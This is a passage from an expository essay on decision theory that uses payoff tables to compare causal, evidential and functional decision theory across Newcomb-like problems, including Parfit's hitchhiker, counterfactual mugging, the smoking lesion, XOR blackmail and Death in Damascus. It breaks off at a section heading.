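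Transparent boxes therefore make no important difference to a theory that selects policies, but they reverse EDT's advice. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the million was there. If she would take one box without looking and both after looking, the blindfold is worth up to $979,000 to her. It has this value only if the Predictor takes it into account. If the Predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing a full box, and she knows that she would take both, wearing the blindfold gives her no reason to expect the million.

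### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He can't enforce the agreement, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, should she pay?

CDT and EDT both recommend against paying, because she is already safe and paying only makes her poorer. If she can foresee in the desert that she will refuse, she can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her behind. FDT recommends paying. The table counts death as $0 and a free rescue as $1,000,000.

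| | Driver expects payment and rescues her | Driver expects no payment and leaves her |
|---|---|---|
| Her policy is to pay | $999,000 | $0 |
| Her policy is to refuse | $1,000,000 | $0 |

This table keeps only the two policies from the previous one on which the chooser takes both boxes if the million is missing, and every payoff is $1,000 lower. If the driver is right 99% of the time, the policy of paying is worth $989,010 and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000, each $1,000 less than the corresponding earlier average.

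Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems precisely equivalent. They differ slightly, because a traveller left in the desert has no choice to make, whereas a chooser with an empty box can still take or leave $1,000. The hitchhiker's problem therefore lacks the two policies that leave the $1,000 beside an empty box. Leaving it brings no benefit, so the absence of these policies doesn't change what any theory recommends.

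Some philosophers nevertheless think that the traveller should pay and that the chooser should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the framing may explain this, because people remember the money on the table in one story and death in the desert in the other. The traveller would also be betraying someone who saved her life if she didn't pay. They conclude that we shouldn't trust intuitions that vary so much with how the story is told. But someone who pays out of gratitude or because she promised has a reason that the payoff table leaves out. To test intuitions about decision theory alone, a designer would have to replace the driver with something to which the traveller owes nothing.

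The stories also differ in what the chooser can do beforehand. The traveller talks to the driver before he decides whether to rescue her, so if she can make herself intend to pay, her intention may cause him to do so. CDT then recommends forming the intention, but it still recommends breaking her promise to pay once she is in the city.

### A variant with two payoffs swapped

lsusr (2023), in *Newcomb Variant*, posted a shorter puzzle with the same structure on the LessWrong forum. The chooser keeps whatever is in any box she opens. An omniscient Predictor has worked out what she would do if she opened the first of two boxes and found $100. If she would go on to open the second, it put nothing in either box. If she would stop, it put $100 in each. She opens the first box and finds $100. Should she open the second?

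That is the corrected version. In the first one, lsusr had accidentally swapped the two amounts.

| Policy on finding $100 | As first posted | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Open the second box | $100 in each box; she gets $200 | Nothing in either box; she gets $0 |
| Stop | Nothing in either box; she gets $0 | $100 in each box; she gets $100 |

In the first version, opening the second box is better both as an act and as a policy, so no theory gives a reason not to. But lsusr's own answer was to leave it closed.

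Readers found the mistake in different ways. Measure suggested that lsusr had swapped the two amounts. David Joshua Sartor worked through the puzzle as written, concluded that he should open both boxes, and asked whether he or lsusr had gone wrong. Another reader, Ben, first argued that someone with a policy of opening both boxes would get nothing. Heighn asked why, since the Predictor was supposed to put $100 in each box for such a person. Ben realised that he had read the puzzle backwards, agreed that one should obviously open both, and noticed that the published answer made sense only for the puzzle he had imagined. lsusr then confirmed the error and swapped the amounts.

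Mistakes are easy to miss in a familiar story, as Ben's misreading shows. He knew that Predictors usually reward restraint, so he filled in the payoffs he expected. A designer can tabulate the result of each policy before publishing to check that at least two theories recommend different choices.

The corrected version is the hitchhiker's problem with a rescue worth $200 and a fare of $100. If the Predictor could make mistakes, stopping would be worth $100p and opening the second box $200q, where p and q are the probabilities of finding money given each policy. If the Predictor is equally accurate for both kinds of chooser, stopping is the better policy only if that accuracy is above two-thirds. These prizes favour restraint much less than those in the desert, where paying is the better policy as long as the driver predicts slightly better than chance.

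lsusr's reason for leaving the box closed is that a chooser who opens it must be in the Predictor's simulation, and that opening it will end the simulation and kill her. Two objections in the comments tell against this. Ben pointed out that the simulation will end whatever she does, so she gains nothing for herself by stopping. Vladimir Nesov added that the Predictor could work out what she would do without simulating her at all. Neither objection affects the argument from policies, which needs only an accurate forecast.

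lsusr also asked how someone who hadn't yet opened a box could make at least $250. A reader proposed resolving to open the second box only if the New York Yankees won that day's baseball game. The contents of the first box would then reveal the result in time to place a bet. The reader's instructions were to bet on the Yankees after finding $100, which was right for the puzzle as first posted. In the corrected version, $100 means that they will lose. Either way, a chooser who can see an infallible forecast of her act can learn about anything on which she makes that act depend.

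### Throwing away a visible thousand

The obvious objection to taking one box when both are transparent is that it gives up $1,000. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, bases this objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If someone is certain which state she is in and what the payoff of each act would be, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. A chooser who sees $1,001,000 in front of her meets both conditions. Schwarz agrees that taking both boxes is rational here, because it guarantees her $1,000 more. He accepts, though, that nearly all one-boxers leave with a million and most two-boxers with $1,000.

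The reply is that her response to a full box is part of the policy that the Predictor forecast, so someone who would take the extra thousand will almost never see a full box. If the Predictor is infallible, nobody ever collects $1,001,000, and a one-boxer gives up a sum that no other policy could have won. Yudkowsky and Soares add that both CDT and EDT would tell the chooser to bind herself to one box if she had enough warning. They argue that it must then be rational to act as though she had done so, which also saves the trouble and expense of binding herself.

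The critic can agree with that reply about who gets rich and still reject its conclusion, because it may be rational to adopt a policy in advance and irrational to carry it out later. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept this kind of inconsistency over time. For them, once the chooser sees a full box, she is choosing between two acts rather than selecting a policy, and one of the acts pays $1,000 more.

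MacAskill makes the objection more vivid with a case called Bomb. The chooser must take one of two open boxes. She can see that the left box contains a bomb, which will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is safe but costs her $100. The Predictor simulated her earlier and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the left box, because if her decision procedure had chosen left in the simulation too, there would have been no bomb and she could have saved $100.

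The value of a policy of taking the left box depends on how often the Predictor errs. If we again count death as a loss of $1,000,000, the policy costs $10,000 on average with a Predictor that is wrong 1% of the time, and $1 with one that is wrong once in a million. The policy of paying costs about $100 in either case. FDT's advice is therefore a good policy only if the Predictor errs less than about once in 10,000 cases. Very few people who follow it will then see a bomb, but those who do will burn to death to save $100.

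A 2025 defence of FDT, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, bases its case for one-boxing on subjunctive dependence, the link between the forecast and the chooser's procedure. But a critic may accept that link and still deny that the chooser should act on it once she can see the forecast.

### Counterfactual mugging

In Bomb, a good policy harms its followers only when the Predictor makes a mistake. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case where a good policy costs its followers money half the time even if the Predictor is always right.

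The Predictor, which never lies, tells the chooser that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and the Predictor now asks for the $100. Her choice will have no other consequences, and she will never meet the Predictor again.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
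| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy. But she has to pay only if the coin lands tails, and by then paying loses her $100 and gains her nothing. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, she should refuse under CDT and EDT and pay under updateless decision theory, while the answer under timeless decision theory is undefined. She should also pay under FDT if we use MacDermott and colleagues' formula, which leaves out what the chooser has observed. Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the offer recurs, for the ordinary causal reason that paying now makes a future $10,000 more likely.

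Nesov rules out two easier reasons for paying. The chooser can't have committed to paying beforehand, because she first hears of the game after the toss. She also can't be paying to benefit a counterpart in another branch of a quantum universe, because the coin lands tails in nearly all the branches.

This problem looks like Newcomb's if we allow that the Predictor may be wrong and average over the coin toss. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 if the Predictor expects her to pay and −$50 if it doesn't, while refusing is worth $5,000 and $0 in the same two cases. Adding $50 to every figure gives Newcomb's table with M = $5,000 and T = $50. Someone who chose a policy before the toss, but after the Predictor had formed its expectation, would therefore face the same conflict as the chooser in Newcomb's problem.

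But Nesov's chooser has seen the coin, and averaging over it removes what makes her problem distinctive. With transparent boxes, the chooser would probably have seen something else if her policy had been different, whereas here the coin would have landed tails whatever her policy was. If the Predictor is infallible, every one-boxer with transparent boxes leaves richer than every two-boxer, but everyone who pays on tails leaves $100 poorer than everyone who refuses on tails. To recommend paying, a theory has to give weight to the $10,000 the chooser would have received on heads, even though she knows the coin landed tails. Newcomb's problem never requires a theory to count money from a situation the chooser knows didn't occur, so this case doesn't reduce to it.

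The offer becomes Newcomb's problem if the Predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives her $10,000 if she would also have paid after the other result. Whichever side she sees, paying leaves her with $9,900 or −$100, and refusing leaves her with $10,000 or $0. This is Newcomb's table with M = $10,000 and T = $100. Her choice is evidence about what she would have done after the other result, so EDT recommends paying if p − q exceeds 0.01, and she doesn't need to disregard the coin. In Nesov's version, paying on tails is evidence only about a reward she can no longer receive.

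According to one comment on Nesov's post, paying may not be the best policy. The comment introduces "No-mega", an equally reliable being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay. If x is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Nesov's Predictor, paying is worth $4,950(1 − x) on average and refusing is worth $10,000x. Paying is better only if x is below about 0.33.

Other readers replied that the chooser knows which being she has met, so No-mega is irrelevant. Theories that update on what they observe can give that reply, but they recommend refusing anyway. An updateless theory must specify which of her observations she should set aside. If she disregards the coin but keeps her knowledge of whom she has met, she should pay. If she disregards both, her decision depends on how likely she would have thought each being was before she met either, which the story doesn't specify.

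### A Predictor that may not have moved yet

In all these cases, the chooser knows whether the Predictor has already acted. Bostrom (2001), in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, removes that knowledge. One box holds the small prize, as usual. The Predictor may already have predicted her choice and either filled the other box or left it empty. Or it may be waiting to see what she does, and will then put the million there only if she takes that box alone. The Predictor moves first in about half of such cases.

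There is also a Metapredictor, which has an excellent record of predicting both the Predictor and the chooser. It tells the chooser that either she will take both boxes and the Predictor will move after her, or she will take one box and the Predictor has already moved.

EDT applies straightforwardly here. If she takes one box, the Predictor has already moved and very probably foresaw her choice. If she takes both, it will see her do so and leave the second box empty. With a Predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $1,000. For EDT, the problem is equivalent to Newcomb's problem with a Predictor that recognises 99% of one-boxers and every two-boxer.

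CDT's answer depends on how likely she thinks it is that the Predictor has already moved. Call that probability h. If the Predictor has moved, taking both boxes gains her $1,000. If it hasn't, taking one box causes it to supply the million, which is better by $999,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher causal expected utility when

(1 − h)M > T,

or when 1 − h is greater than 0.001. Without the Metapredictor, h would be about one half and CDT would recommend one box by $499,000.

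The Metapredictor's statement makes h depend on what she expects herself to do, so, as Bostrom says, each preliminary decision undermines itself. If she expects to take both boxes, she should think the Predictor is still waiting, and under CDT she should then take only one. If she expects to take only one, she should think the Predictor has already moved, and under CDT she should then take both.

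In this case, the chooser is unsure whether her act can influence what is in the box, and her act is evidence about whether it can. In the standard problem, she knows that it can't. Lewis's dependency hypotheses describe the causal structure she is unsure about, so CDT can assign a value to each act, but it gives no stable recommendation.

The instability that Bostrom describes arises only if the Metapredictor is wrong less than once in 1,000 times. Suppose instead that its statements of this kind are true 99% of the time, whichever act the chooser performs. If she is sure that she will take one box, she still thinks there is a 1% chance that the Predictor hasn't moved. Taking one box then has an expected causal advantage of $9,000 over taking both, so CDT endorses the decision she has already reached.

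## The smoking lesion and other cases where the choice is only evidence

The smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1980), has no Predictor. In its imaginary world, smoking is harmless. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. The chooser can't find out whether she has the lesion or do anything about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Neal knows of nobody who thinks she should refrain from smoking.

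Gibbard and Harper's King Solomon faces the same kind of choice. He wants another man's wife. He has read that kings who lack charisma tend to act unjustly and also tend to lose their thrones in revolts, though their unjust acts don't cause the revolts. Sending for the woman would be evidence that he lacks charisma, but it wouldn't make him less charismatic.

### Newcomb's table with cancer in it

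The payoffs of the smoking lesion are those of Newcomb's problem.

| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Refraining | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Smoking | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Here p is the probability that she does not get cancer given that she refrains from smoking, and q is the same probability given that she smokes. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, p is 0.99 and q is 0.01. Under EDT, refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking is worth $11,000. Under CDT, smoking is worth $1,000 more than refraining because it has no effect on cancer.

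EDT can recommend refraining even when the link between the lesion and smoking is much weaker. If d is the proportion of smokers with the lesion minus the proportion of non-smokers with it, then p − q is 0.98d. EDT recommends refraining once d exceeds about 0.00102, or roughly one more case per thousand smokers than per thousand non-smokers.

Yudkowsky and Soares turn their model of Newcomb's problem into a model of the smoking lesion by renaming its parts. A disposition to one-box becomes the absence of the lesion, the forecast becomes the presence or absence of cancer, and the Predictor's accuracy becomes the patient's luck. EDT and CDT each make the same calculation in both problems, so the problems are equivalent for both theories.

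They are not equivalent for FDT, because cancer doesn't depend on what the chooser's decision procedure returns. To calculate FDT's answer, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the lesion changes what she wants. With the lesion, she values smoking at $1,000, and without it, she would rather lose a dollar than smoke. She can't tell which desires she has, so she doesn't know which of two decision functions controls her act.

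Let λ be the probability she assigns to having the lesion. Under FDT, she sets the output of the function that goes with wanting to smoke. That output doesn't change λ, and it controls her act only if she has the lesion. Smoking is therefore better by λ × $1,000. If λ is 50%, FDT favours smoking by $500.

The smoking lesion became a standard test between EDT and FDT because the two theories agree on Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper argued that a consistent chooser must either take both boxes and smoke, as CDT recommends, or take one box and refrain, as EDT recommends. FDT's supporters think the best chooser takes one box and smokes. They need a case like the smoking lesion to show that FDT can win the million in Newcomb's problem, as EDT does, without agreeing with EDT in every case.

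### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT can reply that it recommends smoking too. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this defence in the 1980s. It assumes that the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to, and that the chooser will notice this desire, or "tickle", before she decides. The desire is already evidence that she has the lesion, and acting on it adds no further evidence.

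Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90% of people with it feel the urge to smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Nearly everyone who feels the urge smokes, and nearly everyone else refrains. A chooser who ignored whether she felt the urge herself would put p at about 0.892 and q at about 0.108. EDT would then value refraining at $892,000 and smoking at $109,000.

If she notices the urge, she is 90% likely to have the lesion whether or not she smokes, so p falls to 0.108 while q stays the same. Refraining is now worth $108,000 and smoking is still worth $109,000, so EDT recommends smoking. The same defence works for Solomon if a lack of charisma leads kings to act unjustly only by strengthening desires they can feel.

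Neal suspects the defence is "perhaps too clever". He doubts that it explains why nearly everyone thinks the chooser should smoke, and suggests that people reason causally and that the tickle is a later attempt to remove causation from their reasoning. But EDT only has to agree with the common judgement, whatever leads people to make it. It is harder to answer Ahmed's observation that the case can't help us choose between EDT and CDT if the chooser can feel the tickle, because the two theories then agree. The defence protects EDT in realistic versions of the case, but not when the chooser can't tell what she wants, as in the version Yudkowsky and Soares use. Eells objected that such ignorance of one's own desires is unrealistic, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree.

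Whether the defence also applies to Newcomb's problem depends on what the Predictor detects. If it detects an inclination the chooser can feel, her act is no further evidence about what is in the box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Ahmed thought the participants in Shafir and Tversky's experiment might have believed the supposed computer program worked this way, in which case they did not face a genuine Newcomb problem. If the Predictor relies on something she can't detect, feeling an inclination doesn't make p and q equal, and EDT still recommends taking one box.

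Eells went further and argued that for a rational chooser who knows her own beliefs and desires, the act is never evidence about the forecast. On his view, EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem as well. Neal replies that this requires everyone who faces the Predictor to be perfectly rational. They would then all make the same choice, and the Predictor would need no skill to predict it. An evidential decision theorist who wants to smoke and also take one box therefore has to use the narrower defence, which relies on a desire she can feel.

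### A lesion that changes how people decide

The narrower defence fails if the lesion affects smoking without affecting desire. Neal describes a world where everyone wants to smoke and once believed, wrongly, that smoking was correlated with cancer but didn't cause it. Some people smoked anyway and others refrained. Researchers later find that the two really are correlated. In a trial that randomly assigns people to smoke or not, both groups get cancer at the same rate, and interviews show that smokers and non-smokers have the same beliefs and desires.

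The remaining explanation is that the lesion influences people's decision rules. Those who have it tend to follow a rule such as CDT, which recommends smoking, while the others tend to follow one that recommends refraining. Both groups think they are being rational. The chooser has no tickle to reveal whether she has the lesion, so EDT recommends refraining. CDT recommends smoking, and FDT should too, because the lesion affects which procedure she follows but doesn't depend on that procedure's output.

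Ahmed had dismissed this kind of lesion as absurd. He argued that a lesion that promotes smoking should also do so among people who have never heard of the correlation. CDT and EDT give those people the same advice, so the lesion must work in some other way. Neal answers that everyone in his story knows about the correlation. Eells objected instead that a common cause could change a rational person's beliefs and desires but not her choice of decision rule. That would be true of people who never make mistakes about decision theory, but the long dispute over Newcomb's problem suggests that many careful people do, whichever side is right.

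The story still works only if the chooser does not know which rule she will follow. A convinced evidential decision theorist who knew she was one would already have good evidence that she lacked the lesion. Smoking might then provide little further evidence, and EDT would permit it. Her knowledge of her own decision rule therefore plays the role of the tickle, though people are probably worse at identifying their decision rules than their cravings.

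Neal thinks the chooser should smoke here too. He compares her to someone who notices that the people she considers rational get cancer more often than those she considers irrational. That person would hardly expect to protect her health by doing something she thought was irrational.

He also imagines offering her a test for the lesion at a small price. Under CDT, the test is a waste of money. He thinks that under EDT she should buy it and then smoke whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational. But, as with Pollock's genetic test, this follows from EDT only if she is already almost sure that she will refrain. If she is undecided, EDT implies that she should refuse the test even if it is free, which many people will find just as odd.

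### The lesion in equations

Sjölander makes these causal assumptions explicit with structural equations. He writes G for the lesion, A for smoking, Y for cancer and U for utility:

- G := f_G(ε_G)
- A := f_A(G, ε_A)
- Y := f_Y(G, A, ε_Y)
- U := f_U(A, Y, ε_U)

The sign ":=" means that the things on the right cause the thing on the left. Each ε stands for all the other influences on a variable, such as parental genes in the case of the lesion. These influences are independent of one another, so any common cause of smoking and cancer must appear in the equations as its own variable. A person is one complete set of values for the ε terms.

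EDT compares the average utility of people who smoke with that of people who don't. For CDT, Sjölander deletes the second equation, sets A to "smoke" for everyone and calculates the average utility, then does the same for "refrain". The lesion is the same in both calculations because its equation doesn't depend on A.

In the usual story, smoking has no effect on cancer, so A would not appear in the third equation. Sjölander includes it so that smoking can cause cancer in some people. With the payoffs used above, EDT recommends refraining if the cancer rate is more than 0.1 percentage points higher among smokers than among non-smokers. CDT recommends refraining if making everyone smoke would raise the cancer rate by more than that amount. The two theories disagree when the observed difference or the causal effect, but not both, exceeds this threshold.

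Sjölander then adds two variables. D is the decision theory a person follows, and B, as we can call it, is her model of the world. The equation for smoking becomes

A := f_A(D, B, G, ε_A).

For someone who follows EDT or CDT, D and B completely determine the act. The lesion can therefore affect who smokes only if some people follow another theory or the lesion influences D or B. Sjölander allows for the second possibility by adding G to the equation for D, B or both. Adding it to the equation for D gives Neal's version, in which the lesion changes how people decide.

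Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint about the original story. If everyone followed EDT and believed in the correlation, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation. An evidential chooser's beliefs can be accurate only if she lives among people who decide differently and doesn't realise it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, even though FDT gives the popular answer.

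Even with G in the equation for D, the smoking lesion problem is not equivalent to Newcomb's problem for FDT, because D directly influences the Predictor's forecast but not cancer.

### Cosmic rays and termites

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer other cases against EDT. In one, the chooser can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would have done, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she is almost certain that she will take the $1, taking the $100 would be strong evidence that a ray had struck her, so EDT recommends the $1. CDT and FDT recommend the $100.

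EDT goes wrong here only if she starts with an extreme belief about herself. To cancel the extra $99, taking the $100 has to raise her probability of having been struck by at least 0.099. This happens only if she thinks she is at most about nine times as likely to choose the $100 freely as to be struck by a ray. If she expects to take the $100, EDT recommends taking it.

XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein devised, is more troublesome because it doesn't depend on such a belief. ("XOR" is the logical term for "exactly one of two".) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

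1. The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
2. The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this, and she knows that it is true. Assume that the predictor is infallible.

| Her policy | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 |
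| Refuse on receiving the letter | No letter; she loses nothing | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000,000 |

Once the letter has arrived, EDT recommends paying. By its reasoning, if she pays, the house must be free of termites and she loses only $1,000, but if she refuses, it must have termites and she loses $1,000,000. CDT recommends refusing, because the house either has termites or doesn't, and paying makes her $1,000 poorer in both cases.

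For these two theories, this is exactly Newcomb's problem with an infallible Predictor. Paying costs $1,000 if there are no termites and would cost $1,001,000 if there were. Refusing costs nothing if there are no termites and $1,000,000 if there are. Adding $1,001,000 to every payoff gives the original table, where paying corresponds to one-boxing and a sound house to a full box.

FDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but refusing here, even though a predictor models the chooser's reasoning in both. The forecast determines whether she gets the large prize in Newcomb's problem, but here it determines whether she gets a letter and has no effect on whether the house has termites. If 10% of houses have termites, a policy of paying costs $100,900 on average, compared with $100,000 for refusing. The $900 difference is the $1,000 payment multiplied by the 90% chance that the house is sound.

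Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose much less than those who refuse, because the predictor writes only to payers whose houses are sound and refusers whose houses are infested. Termites are equally common among payers and refusers overall. A predictor that knows someone follows EDT can collect $1,000 from her whenever her house is sound.

The tickle defence doesn't help her. Even if she knows her desires perfectly and is nearly certain that she will pay, she must still conclude that the house has termites if she refuses. The forecast matches the act itself, so nothing she notices about herself beforehand can stop the act from being evidence. She could escape this reasoning only if she were so certain of refusing that paying had a probability of zero, because EDT can't evaluate an act with no chance of happening. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory shouldn't depend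 on someone first identifying the best act and then convincing the chooser that she will perform it.

XOR blackmail is a better test of EDT than the smoking lesion, but it can't fully replace the lesion. Updateless EDT evaluates the policy before the letter arrives, when a policy of paying is no evidence about termites, so it recommends refusing, as FDT does. A designer still needs something like the lesion to separate those two theories.

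### One prediction for everybody

Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem connects the smoking lesion to the standard case. The Predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population. If more than half would take one box, the Predictor puts the million in everyone's opaque box. Otherwise it leaves every opaque box empty. It tells the participants that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, but not which.

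Suppose R is 0.8. The chooser starts out thinking that 80% and 20% are equally likely, and she regards herself as typical. If she takes one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

By the same reasoning, it is 0.2 if she takes both. Under EDT, the expected value is $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing, the same as with a standard Predictor that is right 80% of the time. Under CDT, she should take both boxes, since she can't change what the majority would do.

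To find an R that is true when people believe it, the Predictor stages trial runs, like those for the category-based Predictor, and changes R until the share of one-boxers is close to R or 1 − R. Neal expects this to work as long as people's choices change smoothly with R. At an R of 0.5, almost everyone should take both boxes, so the share of one-boxers is well below 1 − R. At an R of 1, the share can't be below 1 − R, which is zero, so it must equal 1 − R somewhere in between.

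This reasoning shows only that there must be a case where one-boxers are the minority and the boxes are empty. A chooser who worked that out might become suspicious, but EDT's advice wouldn't necessarily change. If she were 90% sure that the share was 20%, p would be about 0.31 and q about 0.03, still far enough apart for EDT to recommend taking one box.

The chooser also has to think she is typical of the population, and she must know her category, because there is only one. Neal suggests leaving out unusual people and using a population whose opinions nobody is likely to know, such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week.

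Neal's argument has four steps, and the impersonal problem is the third. People agree that the chooser should smoke if the lesion affects her desires. Neal argues that she should also smoke if it affects her decision rule, and that the impersonal problem has the same structure. If the population is all the adults in Toronto, a common cause such as shared genes, the climate or a popular book may influence both her choice and the majority's. Taking both boxes is better whichever cause is at work. Finally, Neal argues that the same is true with a standard Predictor that sorts people into categories.

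The strongest reason to resist this last step is that one-boxers end up richer in only one of the two problems. In the impersonal problem, everyone finds the million or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers from the same population. With a standard Predictor that is right 80% of the time, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Someone who takes one box because one-boxers end up richer can therefore consistently take both in the impersonal problem. An evidential decision theorist can't give this reply, because p and q are the same in both problems and EDT must recommend one box in both.

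Neal could give a good answer when the Predictor uses categories, which in effect creates a separate impersonal problem for each category. Within a category, one-boxers and two-boxers are equally likely to find the million, so the two-boxers are $1,000 richer on average. One-boxers do better overall only because more of them belong to categories for which the Predictor usually forecasts one-boxing. This answer doesn't work if the Predictor simulates each person accurately, because one-boxers and two-boxers then never share a forecast, but Neal recommends taking one box in that case.

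## Problems in which each choice is evidence against itself

A chooser who follows CDT in Newcomb's problem can become certain that she will take both boxes and still think that taking both is better. But in Bostrom's Metapredictor problem, each tentative decision gives her a reason to reverse it. Simpler problems have the same effect, and some critics of CDT think they are better evidence against it than Newcomb's problem is.

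### Death in Damascus

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) adapted the best-known case from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight and finds Death waiting there. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book filled in weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. The man will die if and only if the book names the city he is in.

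Suppose that survival is worth $1,000,000 to him and death $0.

| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| He stays in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| He goes to Aleppo | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Suppose also that the book is right 99% of the time about people who end up in each city. If the man assigns probability *a* to going to Aleppo, he should assign probability 0.99*a* + 0.01(1 − *a*) to the book naming Aleppo. CDT's advice then depends on what he expects to do.

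| Probability that he goes to Aleppo | Probability that the book names Aleppo | CDT's value for staying | CDT's value for going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.108 | $108,000 | $892,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.892 | $892,000 | $108,000 |

Whether the man expects to stay or go, he should do the other. Under EDT, both cities are worth $10,000, so neither is better. FDT gives the same values if Death predicts by modelling people's reasoning.

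A small cost of travel separates the theories. Say that the camel costs $1,000. Going is then worth $9,000 under EDT and staying is still worth $10,000, so the man should stay. *Death in Damascus*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, explains that EDT regards him as doomed in both cities and picks the one where he will spend his last days more comfortably. Under CDT, let x be his probability that the book names Aleppo. Going is better when

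(1 − x)M − T > xM,

or when x is below (1 − r)/2, which is 0.4995. The cost has hardly moved the point at which CDT's advice reverses, so a man who is fairly sure that he will stay should still buy the camel.

Arif Ahmed has added a merchant to the story. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a coin that even Death cannot predict, and the man can let it decide where he goes. If the fee is $1,000 and the camel is free, the coin is worth $499,000 under EDT, and choosing a city himself is worth $10,000. But CDT never recommends paying. The values it gives the two cities always add up to $1,000,000, so at least one city is worth $500,000 or more, and CDT recommends going there instead of buying the coin toss.

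The story leaves out how Death decides whom to warn, which matters to a theory that selects policies. According to the wiki entry, Death can't warn everyone who is about to die whatever their policy, because some people would die in Damascus without a warning but would escape to Aleppo if warned. An updateless chooser therefore must know the rule for giving warnings before she can evaluate a policy of fleeing or staying.

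### Why this is not Newcomb's problem retold

Both stories have a reliable predictor and a choice between two acts, but they are not equivalent for CDT. Suppose act B is dominant in some problem. Relabelling the acts and states only rearranges the rows and columns of the table, and rescaling never changes which of two payoffs is higher, so B's payoff is still the highest in every column. Every equivalent problem therefore has a dominant act too.

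Newcomb's problem has a dominant act, two-boxing, but the man in Damascus has none, because going to Aleppo is better if the book names Damascus and staying is better if it names Aleppo. No relabelling or rescaling can turn one problem into the other, even if the man has to pay for a camel to make the trip.

The proof works only for states that the acts don't influence. When travel costs $1,000, staying is $1,000 better whether the book is right or wrong. But the man's choice of city helps determine whether the book is right, so CDT can't use this comparison, although EDT can. For EDT, the version with the camel is equivalent to Newcomb's table, with staying as two-boxing and a mistake in the book as a full box. A mistake has a probability of 0.01 whatever he does, so p equals q, as in a Newcomb problem where the Predictor has no skill. EDT and CDT agree about that problem, so their disagreement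 about Damascus must have another source.

### The electrical outlets

We can also use dominance to recognize when a new story is Newcomb's problem. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) is a short comic play in which Professor Causey keeps sticking his finger into electrical outlets and getting shocked. He tells a visitor, Ms. Neutra, that he does it to be shocked less. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it.

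| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Not touching | A worse shock, delivered remotely | Nothing |
| Touching | An ordinary shock | A pleasant melody |

The scanners are so accurate that, as far as Causey knows, nobody has ever heard the melody or felt the worse shock. People who walk past are unharmed.

Touching the outlet is Causey's dominant choice, even though he seems to defeat himself as thoroughly as the man who flees to Aleppo. The surer he is that he will touch it, the surer he is of a shock, but touching still gets him the milder shock. If the ordinary shock is worth −10, the worse shock −11 and the melody 1, adding 11 to every payoff gives Newcomb's table with M = 11 and T = 1, where touching the outlet corresponds to two-boxing.

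In the next scene, Professor Evidentia prepares to fire a stun gun at Neutra for Neutra's own good. Last week, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would fire, and gave Neutra 20 shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. This is Newcomb's problem too, with M = 20 and T = 1, and firing the gun is one-boxing. When Neutra tries to say whether she was shocked last week, Evidentia covers her own ears. If Evidentia found out, she would have no reason to fire, and the device would have predicted that.

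Elga agrees with both professors that they face the same choice apart from "inessential window dressing". Both professors seem irrational, but a theory on which both are irrational would have to treat equivalent problems differently. He suspects that our intuitions are wrong in at least one of the cases, perhaps because we can't quite believe that the outlets aren't ordinary.

### The psychopath button

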